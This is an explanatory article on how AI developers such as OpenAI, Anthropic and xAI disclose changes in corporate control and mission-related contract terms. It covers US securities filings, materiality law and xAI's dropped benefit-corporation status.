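# How AI developers disclose changes in control and in contract terms tied to their mission

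## Who controls an AI developer, and who learns when that changes

An AI developer is a company that trains large AI models and sells access to them or builds products on them. Several of the best-known developers have said publicly that they exist for something besides profit. OpenAI, which makes ChatGPT, started in 2015 as a nonprofit with the mission of ensuring that artificial general intelligence (AGI, roughly an AI system that matches people across most kinds of work) benefits all of humanity. Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, has a similar aim in its founding documents. Founders back such promises with legal arrangements such as a nonprofit or trust that picks the directors, a clause stating the company's purpose, or a term in a contract with a big investor.

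Directors and shareholders can rewrite a developer's purpose clause, and two executives can renegotiate a contract in private. US law requires companies to tell certain people about certain changes, but legislators wrote those rules to protect shareholders, investors and charitable assets, not to help the public check whether an AI developer is still held to its mission. A member of the public may learn of a change in advance, long afterwards or never, depending mostly on what kind of company the developer is and where in its structure the change took place.

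### Where control sits

A control right is a legal power to appoint or remove directors, vote on or veto major decisions, or amend the company's governing documents. People hold these rights through several legal instruments, so an outsider who has read only one can easily misjudge who controls the company.

A company's charter is the certificate or articles of incorporation that it files with a US state. It sets the company's purpose and the rights that go with its shares. Most charters permit any lawful business without naming a more specific purpose. A public benefit corporation (PBC) is a for-profit company whose charter must name at least one specific public benefit. Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), the document with which it offered shares to the public, gives the company's public benefit as the responsible development and maintenance of advanced AI for humanity's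 long-term good. Under the Delaware Code's *Public Benefit Corporations* subchapter, the directors of a PBC must balance the shareholders' financial interests, the interests of people whom the company's conduct materially affects, and the benefit named in the charter.

This duty is easy to meet, because any informed and disinterested decision satisfies it unless "no person of ordinary, sound judgment would approve" it. Directors owe no enforceable duty to the people the benefit is meant for. Only shareholders can sue over how directors strike the balance. The company must also report its progress to shareholders at least every two years, but it has no general duty to publish the report. Outsiders who care about the mission can therefore neither vote nor sue. They can only apply public pressure, and to do that they must know about the change.

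Share classes also affect who controls a company, because founders can sell most of the stock and still keep most of the votes. Suppose a company has 100 shares, and its founder owns ten that carry ten votes each, while the other 90 carry one vote each. The founder then has 100 of the 190 votes, about 53%, with a tenth of the stock. Mark Zuckerberg at Meta and Evan Spiegel at Snap both hold shares with extra votes, as The Next Web's *Anthropic is preparing supervoting shares for its founders before the IPO* noted.

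Anthropic's version is more elaborate. The company has five classes of common stock and offered the public only one of them, as Lichtenberg noted in *Anthropic’s dual-class share structure borrows ideas from Mark Zuckerberg, Elon Musk* (2026). One class is a single share, which the seven co-founders hold through a company of their own. It has no claim on profits, but it carries 50.1% of the votes on matters that go to shareholders generally. Because that percentage is fixed, issuing new stock to other people doesn't dilute the founders' vote, as it would if they held ordinary supervoting shares.

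Directors, not shareholders, run a company, and they hire and dismiss the chief executive, so the right to appoint directors is usually the control right that matters most from day to day. At most companies, whoever has the most votes also picks the board. At Anthropic, a separate body, the Long-Term Benefit Trust, generally elects most of the directors, while the founders' share dominates the other votes. In *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, a close reading of the filing, Mowshowitz (2026) concluded that the founders and employees together can overrule the trust. If that is right, a person who knew only who appoints the board would be mistaken about who has final control.

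Writing as chair of OpenAI's board, Taylor (2025) announced in *Built to benefit everyone* that the company's nonprofit, now called the OpenAI Foundation, remained in control of the business, which had become a public benefit corporation. The Foundation's stake was worth about $130 billion at the time, but its power over the board comes from a special class of shares, called Class N, and not from the size of that stake. Anthropic also has stock called Class N, but it carries almost no voting rights. A nonprofit has no shareholders, so nobody can take it over by buying it. Its directors can still agree to new terms, though, and the outsiders with legal standing to object are mainly the state attorneys general, who supervise charities.

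Shareholder agreements are the hardest of these documents for outsiders to see. Big investors in a private company usually sign one. It may let them veto a sale of the company or new classes of stock, require them to vote for one another's board candidates, or give them access to the accounts. Anyone can request the company's charter from the state where it is filed, but the parties generally keep the shareholder agreement in their own files, and the charter may not mention the veto.

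### Control by contract

A contract can limit what an AI developer does without changing who holds the votes. The best official evidence comes from the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), the US competition and consumer-protection agency, which in January 2024 ordered five companies to answer questions about Microsoft's partnership with OpenAI and Amazon's and Google's partnerships with Anthropic. Microsoft reportedly invested $13.75 billion, Amazon $8 billion and Google $2.55 billion. According to the FTC's *Partnerships Between Cloud Service Providers and AI Developers* (2025), the deals gave the cloud companies not only equity but also, to varying degrees, rights of consultation, control and exclusivity. Board seats were one possible route of influence. The developers had to spend a large part of the investment on their investor's cloud services, and FTC staff thought such commitments could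 make it harder for a developer to change suppliers.

The staff had to anonymise or aggregate the companies' information, and they warned that a given term might not appear in every deal. The report is therefore good evidence that such terms exist, but readers can infer little from it about any one developer.

An invented case shows how such a term can work. Larkspur AI has a charter that commits it to publishing its safety research for anyone to use. It needs computing power, so it accepts $3 billion in credits from a cloud company. In return, the cloud company gets the exclusive right to sell Larkspur's models, and Larkspur agrees to get its written consent before publishing technical details of any model on sale. A year later, Larkspur's researchers find a way to strip the safeguards from their newest model and want to warn other laboratories. The cloud company has thousands of customers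 using that model and refuses consent. Larkspur could end the deal, but it would have to repay the credits. Larkspur's directors, shareholders and charter have not changed since before the deal.

The consent clause is a mission-relevant contract term, meaning a clause with an investor, customer or partner that affects whether the developer can keep to its stated public purpose. Some of these terms support the mission. For example, a developer might forbid a customer to use its models for certain purposes, and the change to watch for is the deletion of that clause. Amending a term of either kind normally takes two signatures, with no shareholder vote or state filing.

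### Who gets told

A company's disclosures have at least six audiences, who learn different things at different times.

Directors usually learn of a change first, because they have to approve the larger ones. They owe the company confidentiality, so others don't learn of it from them. Directors may also miss a contract amendment that the chief executive had authority to sign alone.

Shareholders normally vote on amendments to the charter. In a private company that vote may draw little notice, because Delaware law lets the holders of enough votes approve a change by written consent, without a meeting, and the company notifies the remaining shareholders afterward. Shareholders have no vote on an ordinary commercial contract, even if it affects the company's mission.

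Employees who hold equity are a separate audience from shareholders, though the two are often grouped together. Many of these employees hold stock options, which are rights to buy shares later at a set price. Until they exercise the options, they are not shareholders and get no vote or shareholder notices. Unusually, one of Anthropic's five classes of stock goes to employees other than the co-founders and lets them vote on a few matters.

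Developers may deal with several regulators, and telling one does not inform the others. Taylor wrote that OpenAI completed its 2025 restructuring after nearly a year of talks with the attorneys general of California and Delaware, so they were discussing possible changes to the plan long before anyone outside could read the final version. On 1 June 2026, Anthropic sent a confidential draft registration to a different agency, the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), which regulates US securities markets. A draft registration is a share-offering document that the SEC reviews before the public may see it. Axios' *Anthropic IPO storylines to watch* treated this as the official start of the company's initial public offering (IPO). Anthropic said in a short public notice that it had not yet set the number of shares or the price, and that the offering would depend on market conditions. The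 public could read a full registration statement only on 26 October, 147 days after the SEC received the first draft. The text may have changed in between, and the June draft need not have contained everything in the October version.

A developer's contract partners can know more about it than regulators do. The FTC found that cloud companies had access to the finances of the developers they partnered with, including figures on customer usage and revenue. A publicly traded partner may also disclose information about a private developer. FTC staff cited Microsoft's quarterly report for September 2024, in which Microsoft stated that it had made total funding commitments of $13 billion to OpenAI. The sentence they quoted gives the amount but not what Microsoft received in return.

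The public is the last to learn through most of these routes. It relies on press releases, documents the law makes public, and leaks. FTC staff said they studied the partnerships because of gaps in public information, and they had legal powers that the public lacks. Amended charters deserve particular suspicion. An amended charter becomes a public record when the state accepts it, and anyone may order a copy, but the state does not alert anybody to the change. A company can therefore truthfully call an amendment public when hardly anyone outside the company knows it exists.

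### Three dates

A change in an AI developer's control or contracts has a date when people decide it, a date when it takes effect and a date when it becomes public. For example, a board might vote in March to give a new investor a veto, the deal might close in June, and a journalist might find out in November. Later accounts may put the change in any of those months, and much of the confusion about AI developers' governance comes from writers who mix up these dates. The decision is the hardest to date, since a board may approve something in principle and settle the terms months later. The parties to a contract can also sign it on one day and make its terms effective from another.

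The disclosure lag is the number of days from a change taking effect to the public learning of it. In the invented case it runs from June to November, about five months. The lag is negative when the public learns of a change before it takes effect. In its filing of 26 October 2026, Anthropic announced that it would issue the founders' 50.1% share immediately before completing its public offering, and its stock began trading on 19 November. Counting from the filing to the first day of trading, the lag is about minus 24 days. The Next Web had reported the plan before the public filing. Such early notice describes only a plan, however, and Anthropic warned on the filing's cover that the information "is not complete and may be changed".

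For OpenAI's restructuring, the lag between effect and publication was closer to zero. Taylor announced on 28 October 2025 that the company "has completed its recapitalization", about when the deal closed. The general plan was already public, but by the time people outside the talks could read the finished terms, objecting was of little use. The two attorneys general had had most of a year to object. For anyone who wants to influence a change, the gap between decision and publication matters more than the gap between effect and publication.

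A charter amendment could count as public when the state accepts it or when someone outside the company reads it and tells others. The disclosure lag is zero under the first definition but may be months under the second. The second definition is the useful one because the measure is meant to track when people actually learn of a change.

### Which developers are private

How much a developer must publish depends heavily on whether its shares trade on an exchange. A reporting company must file annual and quarterly reports with the SEC. It must also report certain important events on Form 8-K, usually within four business days. A private developer has no duty to file any of these.

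Two of the largest AI developers went public in 2026. SpaceX, Elon Musk's rocket company, had recently merged with xAI, his AI developer (Ruwitch, *SpaceX blasts off with a record-breaking $75 billion IPO*, 2026), and began trading on 12 June (Ruwitch, *It's SpaceX's first day on the stock market*, 2026). Anthropic followed on 19 November and raised $81.3 billion (CBS News, *Anthropic shares jump in Nasdaq trading debut after record IPO*, 2026). OpenAI had also been expected to list in 2026, but *OpenAI Delays IPO to First Half of 2027 as Fundraising Continues* (EconoTimes, 2026) reported on 1 December that the company had postponed its listing and was still raising private money.

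| Developer | Status in early December 2026 | Date of listing |
| --- | --- | --- |
| OpenAI | Private | Expected in the first half of 2027 |
| Anthropic | Listed on Nasdaq | 19 November 2026 |
| xAI | Part of SpaceX, which is listed on Nasdaq | 12 June 2026 (SpaceX) |
| Microsoft | Listed on Nasdaq | 1986 |
| Google (through its parent, Alphabet) | Listed on Nasdaq | 2004 |
| Meta | Listed on Nasdaq | 2012 |

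The table describes the present and is a poor guide to earlier years, because xAI, OpenAI and Anthropic were all outside the periodic reporting system until June 2026. They made most of their important structural changes before then. xAI's position is still slightly unusual because the reports that cover it come from SpaceX, which also launches rockets and runs satellites. A change that would transform xAI might look modest in the accounts of the whole group.

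Listing does not give the new shareholders control either. Space Daily's *SpaceX raises a record $75 billion in its Nasdaq debut* (2026) summed up the result as quarterly disclosure "and a founder who keeps control", and Anthropic counts as a "controlled company" under Nasdaq's rules. Listing does change the flow of information and who can go to court. To sue over a Delaware PBC's duty to balance profit and mission, shareholders must together own at least 2% of the stock. At the $1.25 trillion valuation that OpenAI is seeking, 2% is $25 billion. Once a company is listed, the Delaware Code lets shareholders bring the same suit with $2 million worth of shares, if that is less than 2%.

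## What US securities law requires of a private developer

Two federal statutes set most of the rules. The Securities Act of 1933 requires a company that sells shares to register the sale with the SEC or find an exemption. The Securities Exchange Act of 1934 requires ongoing reports from companies whose shares trade on an exchange or have enough holders. A private developer raises money under exemptions from the 1933 Act and stays outside the 1934 Act's reporting system. It must still make a few disclosures, which are easiest to judge by comparison with what a listed company must publish.

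### What a listed company must report

*How to Read an 8-K*, from the SEC's investor-education office, explains the five Form 8-K items that directly concern control and contracts. A company reports under Item 1.01 when it signs a material contract outside the ordinary course of its business, or materially amends one. Item 1.02 covers the early termination of such a contract, but not its scheduled expiration. Item 3.03 covers material changes to the documents that define shareholders' rights, and material limits on those rights that result from issuing another class of stock.

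Item 5.01 applies when control of the company changes hands. The company must name the new controllers, give the percentage of voting securities they own, and describe any arrangement between the old and new groups about electing directors. Item 5.03 requires the company to report an amendment to its charter or bylaws, unless it already disclosed the proposed amendment in the papers it sent to shareholders before a vote. The report must describe the new provision and any provision it replaced.

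A company usually has four business days to file a Form 8-K. WilmerHale's *Keeping Current with Form 8-K* (2024) explains that the first business day after the event counts as day one. A company that signs a contract on a Monday must therefore report it by Friday, and one that signs on a Tuesday has until the following Monday. Barring public holidays, a listed company that files on time discloses an event at most six calendar days after it happens.

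A Form 8-K report of a contract can contain little detail. According to Cooley's *SEC Posts Form 8-K Final Rules*, a guide to the SEC's 2004 expansion of the form, the report must give the date, the parties, any other material relationship between them, and the terms that are material to the company. The SEC dropped a specific requirement to set out each party's rights and obligations. The company usually attaches the contract itself to a later quarterly or annual report, and may redact terms that are immaterial and that it treats as confidential. Those terms could include a clause that matters a great deal to the company's mission.

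The exception for ordinary business leaves out more. The SEC's investor-education office gives the example of a retail chain leasing one more store. An AI developer sells access to its models in the ordinary course of business, so it could probably delete a usage restriction from a customer's contract without filing an 8-K, unless its business depended substantially on that customer. Large cloud contracts are harder to exclude, because few developers could train their models without the supplier. If Larkspur, the invented developer whose cloud supplier could block its safety publications, had been a listed company, it would probably have had to report that contract, but it might still have left the consent clause out of the summary.

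The SEC (2017) confirmed in staff guidance on Form 8-K that these duties extend to subsidiaries, but a subsidiary's contract must be material to the listed parent. Item 1.01 therefore applies to an xAI contract only if the contract is important to SpaceX as a whole. Item 5.03 refers to the listed company's own charter, so SpaceX could probably amend a subsidiary's purpose clause without reporting it under that item.

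Anyone who acquires more than 5% of a class of a listed company's voting stock must file a Schedule 13D or the shorter Schedule 13G. Since February 2024, investors have had five business days to file a first Schedule 13D, instead of ten calendar days. In it, the investor must disclose its purpose, including any plans to change the board or charter, and any contracts it has concerning the company's securities. Schedule 13G is for investors that aren't seeking control, including many institutions, and some of them have until 45 days after the end of the quarter to file.

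In February 2025, SEC staff revised their guidance on which activities disqualify an investor from using the shorter Schedule 13G, a change that Perkins Coie's *2026 Public Company Reporting Season* flagged for companies. An investor can generally still tell management what it thinks, but it may have to file a Schedule 13D if it makes its support for the directors conditional on management adopting its proposals. For outsiders who follow a listed AI developer, a 13D can reveal an investor's plans for the board before any change of control.

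### What a private developer files instead

Most of these duties have no counterpart for a private developer.

| Event | Listed company | Private developer | Who hears from the private developer |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| It signs, amends or ends a material contract | Form 8-K, Items 1.01 and 1.02 | No SEC filing | The other party |
| It changes shareholders' rights | Form 8-K, Item 3.03 | No SEC filing; a state filing if the charter changes | Shareholders, as state law and their contracts require |
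| Control changes hands | Form 8-K, Item 5.01 | No SEC filing | Directors and the shareholders involved |
| It amends its charter | Form 8-K, Item 5.03 | State filing only | Shareholders, and anyone who orders a copy from the state |
| It amends its bylaws | Form 8-K, Item 5.03 | No filing | Directors, and shareholders who vote or ask |
| An investor passes 5% | Schedule 13D or 13G, which the investor files | No filing | The company, from its own share register |
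| It sells shares privately | Form 8-K, Item 3.02, for larger sales | Usually Form D | The public, through the SEC's database |
| It pays staff in shares | Registration and periodic reports | Rule 701(e) disclosure above $10 million in 12 months | The employees who receive the shares |

An SEC rule called Regulation FD generally prohibits listed companies from giving important information to favoured investors before the public. A private developer can tell one investor about a planned change before the others, subject to its contracts and the law on fraud.

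Form D is the only SEC document in the table that a private developer uses to disclose information to the public. A company files it after selling securities under Regulation D, a group of exemptions that start-ups commonly use to raise money. The SEC's *Filing a Form D Notice* (2024) gives the deadline as 15 days after the first sale, which it defines as the date the first investor is irrevocably committed to invest. According to the SEC's *What is Form D?*, the company must amend the notice every year if the offering lasts longer than 12 months, and sooner if certain details change.

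Form D identifies the company, its executive officers and directors, the exemption it used, the date of the first sale and the amount of money involved. It doesn't give the price per share or the terms of the stock, and it generally doesn't name the investors. A new investor can therefore gain the right to choose a director or veto a sale without the form showing it. A reader may notice an unfamiliar director on the list, but the form doesn't give the reason for the appointment.

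Form D has no box for public benefit corporations. In December 2023, xAI filed a Form D for an offering of up to $1 billion, of which it had sold about $135 million. The notice listed the company as a Nevada corporation but didn't show that its charter committed it to a public benefit. A later notice could therefore look much the same whether or not that commitment was still in the charter.

A developer that doesn't file Form D risks little. The SEC's *Electronic Filing and Revision of Form D* (2008) explains that the agency stopped in 1989 making the exemption conditional on filing. The SEC can still take a company to court for not filing, and a court order can bar the company from using the exemptions later. Some companies avoid the form by relying on the statute's broader exemption for private offerings.

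Regulation D doesn't require a company to give investors a standard disclosure document in these sales if all the buyers are accredited investors. That category covers many institutions, and individuals with income above $200,000 or net worth above $1 million. Cleary Gottlieb's *The SEC's Ambitious Deregulatory Rulemaking Agenda* (2026) notes that the SEC set those thresholds in 1982 and has not raised them since. A fund investing $500 million can insist on seeing the company's cloud contract, but a small investor may have to accept whatever information the company offers.

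### What employees receive

An exemption called Rule 701 lets private companies pay employees, consultants and advisers in stock without registering it. Once a company sells more than $10 million of securities this way within 12 months, it must give the recipients extra information, according to the SEC's *Employee Benefit Plans* (2024). For a developer with 1,000 employees, the threshold averages $10,000 per employee, so any large developer that relies on the rule will probably cross it.

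When the SEC (2018) raised the threshold from $5 million, it listed the extra information as a summary of the plan, the risks of the investment and the company's financial statements. The company generally has to provide this information before the sale, but for stock options it can wait until shortly before the employee exercises them. Someone who joins a developer because of its mission and accepts options as part of the pay may therefore see none of this material for years.

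A mission commitment would most naturally come up in the risk section, for instance as a warning that the directors may put safety ahead of profit. A thorough risk section might also warn that the directors could drop the commitment. But Rule 701 doesn't require the company to hand over its charter, shareholder agreement or main commercial contracts, and the company doesn't have to update employees each time one of them changes.

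Companies are wary of disclosing even this much. JD Supra's *Compliance Karma Check on Rule 701* recounts that Credit Karma, a personal-finance company, knew about the rule but withheld financial information from employees who received options over confidentiality concerns. The SEC fined it $160,000 in 2018. That enforcement did not directly benefit the public, since the disclosures go only to the recipients and companies often make them promise secrecy.

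### When the number of shareholders forces a company to report

A company can become a reporting company without offering shares to the public. Section 12(g) of the Exchange Act applies to a company with more than $10 million in assets if enough people hold a class of its shares. Cooley GO's *What Is the 500 Stockholder Rule?* gives the threshold as 2,000 holders of record, or 500 who are not accredited investors. The company counts its holders on the last day of its financial year and has 120 days to register, according to Securities Law Blog. It must then file the same kinds of reports as a listed company.

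The shareholder-count test used to be harder to avoid. Google in 2004 and Facebook in 2012 went public as they reached the earlier limit of 500 holders. Congress raised the limit in the JOBS Act of 2012 and told the SEC not to count people who had received their shares through an employee compensation plan. The SEC wrote that exclusion into its rules in 2016.

Counting only holders "of record" reduces the number further. A holder of record is, roughly, a name on the company's share register, so an investment vehicle with hundreds of members usually counts once. Suppose Larkspur has 150 funds on its register, 6,000 employees with shares from its compensation plan, and 8,000 individuals who bought in through 40 vehicles. More than 14,000 people and funds have a financial interest in the company, but its count under Section 12(g) is 190, the 150 funds plus the 40 vehicles. The vehicles' members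 would be counted individually only if Larkspur knew that the vehicles existed mainly to get round the limit.

Above $10 million in assets, a company's size does not affect whether it can stay private. Even a developer worth a trillion dollars can stay private indefinitely if it limits its number of shareholders of record, and it has a reason to do so if it prefers not to publish its contracts.

### Fraud and the meaning of "material"

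Rule 10b-5 applies to private developers as well as listed ones. It prohibits "any person" from making an untrue statement of a material fact in connection with the purchase or sale of "any security". It also prohibits omitting a material fact when that makes the person's other statements misleading. In *Private Company Lies* (2020), the law professor Elizabeth Pollman points out that courts and scholars developed this law mostly around public companies.

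The SEC enforces securities antifraud law against private firms as well as public ones. In April 2025 it sued the founder of Nate, a shopping app, for allegedly raising more than $42 million with false claims about the company's AI. According to the SEC, Nate told investors that software completed purchases, even though contract workers did much of the work by hand.

The test for whether a fact is material comes from *TSC Industries v. Northway*, a 1976 Supreme Court case that also concerned control of a company. National Industries had bought 34% of TSC and placed five nominees on its ten-member board. TSC then asked its shareholders to approve a sale of its assets to National. Northway, a shareholder, complained that the documents for the vote had not disclosed that National's president chaired TSC's board and that another National executive chaired TSC's executive committee.

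An appeals court had treated a fact as material if a reasonable shareholder "might" consider it important. The Supreme Court thought this would encourage companies to overwhelm shareholders with trivial information, so it required a substantial likelihood that a reasonable shareholder *would* consider the fact important or, put another way, that the fact would have significantly altered the "total mix" of available information. Because the documents had already disclosed National's stake and its five nominees, the Court refused to find the omission of the two chairmanships material as a matter of law. A developer that has disclosed an investor's large stake could try the same argument about a smaller power it left out.

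*Basic v. Levinson* (1988) extended the test to Rule 10b-5 and addressed events that may never happen. Basic, a manufacturer, denied three times that it was in merger talks while it was discussing a merger with Combustion Engineering. Shareholders who had sold before Basic announced the merger sued. Basic argued that talks were immaterial until the parties had agreed on price and structure. The Court rejected that rule and told judges to weigh both the probability of the event and its magnitude, in light of the company's activity as a whole.

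Say that investors value Larkspur at $40 billion. Its directors are considering three changes:

| Possible change | Probability | Effect on value if it happens | Probability × effect | Share of company value |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Sale of Larkspur to its cloud supplier | 15% | $16 billion | $2.4 billion | 6% |
| Cheaper office leases | 95% | $40 million | $38 million | 0.1% |
| End of the safety committee's veto over model releases | 90% | $100 million | $90 million | 0.2% |

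The sale is the least likely of the three but the most clearly material. The Court set no percentage at which a fact becomes material, and judges don't literally run this calculation, but it shows how the test treats mission safeguards. Magnitude means importance to an investor, so the harm an unsafe model might do to other people counts only to the extent that it would affect the company or the investor's decision.

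An investor's lawyer could dispute the last row. If ending the veto also creates a 5% chance of a $20 billion liability, the expected loss is $1 billion, or $900 million after allowing for the 10% chance that the veto survives. That is a little over 2% of Larkspur's value, which might well make the change material. The outcome would then depend on estimates that a private developer knows far more about than its investors do.

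### Silence and half-truths

A developer can often avoid liability by saying nothing. The Supreme Court noted in *Basic* that silence isn't misleading unless there is a duty to speak, and it went further in April 2024 in *Macquarie Infrastructure v. Moab Partners*. Macquarie's subsidiary stored fuel oil, including a high-sulphur type whose use in shipping would soon be restricted by new international limits. Moab, an investor, argued that SEC rules required Macquarie to discuss the threat in its reports, and that failing to do so was fraud.

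The Court unanimously disagreed with the second step. It held that Rule 10b-5(b) covers half-truths but not pure omissions (Justia's summary of *Macquarie Infrastructure Corp. v. Moab Partners, L. P*, 2024). A pure omission is saying nothing when the silence has no particular meaning. Half-truths "state the truth only so far as it goes" and leave out critical qualifications (opinion quoted in Baker and Dikkers, *Macquarie Infrastructure v. Moab*, 2024). In the Court's example, a child who has eaten a whole cake tells a half-truth by admitting only to having had dessert, whereas keeping quiet about it would be a pure omission.

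According to the summary of the Supreme Court's decision in *Macquarie Infrastructure Corp. v. Moab*, investors can still sue when a missing disclosure turns other statements into half-truths, and the SEC can still punish a company for breaking its reporting rules. The reporting rules matter little to a private developer, which files no periodic reports, so its legal exposure comes mainly from the statements it chooses to make.

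Suppose Larkspur, a private AI developer, has long stated on its website that an independent safety committee can veto any model release. In March, its directors remove the veto without announcing it. In May, Larkspur raises money from new investors.

If Larkspur had never mentioned the committee, its silence about the removal would normally be a pure omission. If it repeats the old sentence in its May presentation, it is making a false statement, and the half-truth rule is not needed. If the presentation instead says that the committee "reviews every release", that is still accurate, but investors who remember the veto could reasonably take it to mean that the committee can stop a launch. Such a half-truth remains actionable after *Macquarie*.

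The unchanged web page is a harder case because the sentence was true when Larkspur published it, and courts disagree about when a company must update a statement that later events have made false. Investors would have a better claim if Larkspur sent them a link to the page in May. They would have almost no claim if the website said only that Larkspur "puts safety first", because courts usually consider such language too vague to be material.

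To sue for securities fraud over a false statement about a safeguard, a private plaintiff must have bought or sold securities, and must prove that the company acted knowingly or at least recklessly and that the deception caused a loss. The plaintiff must also show reliance on the statement. Shareholders in listed companies can often do this through the presumption from *Basic* that the market price reflected the false statement. Larkspur's shares have no such market, so its investors would generally have to prove that they relied on the statement themselves. If removing the veto made their shares more valuable, they may have no loss to recover. The SEC doesn't have to prove reliance or loss, but it would still have to prove a material deception connected with a securities transaction. A customer who chose Larkspur because of the veto would have to use consumer-protection law instead.

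### Whether large private companies should disclose more

Critics of the present rules object that a company's effect on society has little to do with how many shareholders of record it has. Donald Langevoort and Robert Thompson made a version of this argument in *"Publicness" in Contemporary Securities Regulation after the JOBS Act* (2013), treating that effect as one reason for public obligations. In *Not Everything Is About Investors* (2020), Ann Lipton goes further and proposes requiring disclosure designed for employees, competitors, customers and the wider public. Lipton observes that these groups have long used disclosures that legislators justified as protection for investors, and that they lose this information when big companies stay private.

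A narrower reform would change how companies count shareholders. Allison Herren Lee, then an SEC commissioner, raised the idea in a 2021 speech in which she expressed concern about the "explosive growth of private markets". The SEC could, for example, count the people behind an investment vehicle rather than the vehicle itself. The SEC had not acted on the idea when *How Would the SEC Revisit the Definition of Securities Held of Record?* (2023) described it as one of the agency's most controversial proposals.

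On the other side, Alexander Platt argues in *Unicorniphobia* (2023) that critics have not shown that being private makes large start-ups especially dangerous, and he doubts that forcing them into the public-company system would make them behave better. Opponents of wider disclosure also point out that professional investors can bargain for the information they need, while public reports cost money and may help competitors. These are good answers to the claim that investors need more protection, but they don't answer Lipton's argument, because a customer or a neighbour of a data centre has no investment agreement through which to bargain.

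A new way of counting shareholders could bring a large private AI developer under Items 5.01 and 5.03, so the public would learn of a new controller or a rewritten purpose clause within days. But disclosure of contract terms would still be patchy because of the exceptions for ordinary business and immaterial terms. Lipton's approach could cover contract terms, but legislators would have to decide which ones the public needs to see, and developers would no doubt argue that some are trade secrets.

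The SEC has been moving towards lighter reporting. In May 2026 it proposed letting companies replace quarterly reports with half-yearly ones on a new Form 10-S (SEC, *Semiannual Reporting*, 2026). Cahill's *SEC Proposed Rules Would Overhaul Public Company Reporting* (2026) said in September that lawyers widely expected the agency to adopt its May proposals soon, despite considerable opposition to half-yearly reporting. That proposal was still pending on 24 November, when Knowledge at Wharton's *How Would Semi-Annual Reporting Affect Firms, Investors, and Capital Formation?* (2026) presented a critique arguing that the SEC had overstated the benefits and understated the harms. The change would not affect the four-day deadline for Form 8-K, but it could delay the publication of contracts that companies attach to their periodic reports.

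SEC chairman Paul Atkins has also discussed a "materiality overlay", according to the Harvard Law School Forum on Corporate Governance's *SEC Chairman Signals Reassessment of Rule 14a-8 Regime*. The overlay would let companies leave out immaterial information even if the SEC's main disclosure regulation calls for it. That would give more weight to the investor-centred test from *TSC* and make it easier for a listed developer to omit facts that matter mainly to its mission.

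Meanwhile, the agency wants to let more individuals invest in private companies. On 30 September 2026 the SEC (2026) proposed changes to the rules for funds through which the public can invest in private markets, and asked whether passing an exam should qualify someone as an accredited investor. The proposals would require some funds to disclose more about their fees, but would not require the private companies in which those funds invest to disclose anything new.

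## xAI drops its public benefit status, 2024 to 2025

Elon Musk founded xAI in 2023 and incorporated it in Nevada as a benefit corporation, that state's version of a PBC. According to The Decoder's *xAI follows OpenAI and Anthropic with benefit corporation structure*, the company's stated purpose was to have a "material positive impact" on the environment and on society as a whole. The wording comes almost unchanged from the Nevada Revised Statutes' *Chapter 78B*, which gives every benefit corporation that general purpose, so it committed xAI only to the legal minimum and to nothing specific to AI.

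State records show that xAI was no longer a public benefit corporation by 9 May 2024. xAI did not announce the change. At the time, Musk was in a legal fight with OpenAI, which he had helped found and which he accused of abandoning its charitable mission. On 28 March 2025, xAI acquired the company that owned the social network X, and it did not resume its public benefit status.

The public learned of the change on 25 August 2025, when CNBC reported it. The disclosure lag, counted from 9 May 2024, was 473 days. MediaPost's *xAI Quietly Rescinds 'Public Benefit Corp' In Nevada* recounts CNBC's findings, and a summary on Dailymotion credits Legal Advocates for Safe Science and Technology with uncovering the filings. The group accused xAI of using the status for publicity and then abandoning it. The group is not neutral, and it later filed a brief opposing xAI's challenge to a California transparency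 law, as Transformer's *The lawsuit that could kill all AI transparency laws* reported. But anyone can check a state filing, so the group's motives have little bearing on whether the change took place. xAI did not respond to questions about the change.

### An out-of-date description

During those 473 days, even people with good reason to check still called xAI a PBC. Musk's lawyer, Marc Toberoff, did so in a court filing of 22 May 2025 in Musk's case against OpenAI. CNBC, which drew attention to the filing, said Toberoff seemed not to know about the change.

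That filing, Elon Musk and xAI's *Second Amended Complaint* (2025), is weaker evidence than it looks because its description of xAI was carried over from the earlier complaint. In a footnote, the plaintiffs explained that a court order had led them to leave the earlier text almost unchanged apart from a few claims. The earlier document, Elon Musk, Shivon Zilis and xAI's *Verified First Amended Complaint* (2024), is better evidence. The plaintiffs filed it on 14 November 2024, six months after xAI dropped the status, and it twice calls xAI a public benefit corporation. In a verified complaint, a party normally swears that the facts are true. xAI was itself a plaintiff, so either nobody who knew of the amendment read the description closely or nobody thought it worth correcting.

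xAI's opponent missed it too. In its counterclaims of 9 April 2025, OpenAI (2025) also described xAI as a PBC formed under Nevada law. OpenAI was defending itself against the charge that it had betrayed a public mission, and would surely have liked to point out that one of its accusers had dropped its own. In May 2025, when OpenAI announced that it would adopt a PBC structure, TechRepublic's *OpenAI Backtracks, Says Nonprofit Will Retain Control* compared the plan to the structures of Anthropic and xAI.

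Three days after CNBC's report, xAI's *Complaint* (2025) in an unrelated trade-secrets case described the company only as "a Nevada corporation". It is unclear whether this was a correction, because a Nevada benefit corporation is also a Nevada corporation, and xAI had used the same description on its Form D in December 2023, while it still had benefit status.

### Who hears about a charter amendment

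Under Nevada's procedure for amending a charter, which FindLaw reproduces, the directors first adopt a resolution that sets out the new text, then submit it to the shareholders. Until then, only the directors and any executives and lawyers who prepared the papers need to know about the amendment.

The shareholders then vote. An ordinary amendment needs a majority of the voting power, but under Chapter 78B, dropping benefit status needs at least two-thirds of the votes in every class and series of stock, including shares that normally carry no vote. If xAI followed the statute, investors with at least two-thirds of the votes in each class and series approved the change. They had no legal duty to tell anyone else.

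xAI also may not have had to tell the rest of its shareholders. Another Nevada statute, NRS 78.320, lets shareholders act by signing a written consent, without the company calling a meeting or giving notice. A shareholder whose signature the company didn't need could remain unaware of the amendment after it took effect. Chapter 78B entitles every class to vote, but it measures approval by the proportion of votes in favour, and signed consents can supply that proportion.

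Finally, an officer signs a certificate containing the amendment and the result of the vote, and files it with Nevada's Secretary of State. The company doesn't have to give a reason for the amendment. Under *NRS 78.765* of the Nevada Revised Statutes, the fee is $175 if the amendment doesn't increase the authorised stock. The change takes effect on filing, or on a later date named in the certificate, up to 90 days after filing. The certificate then joins the public file, where anyone can order a copy.

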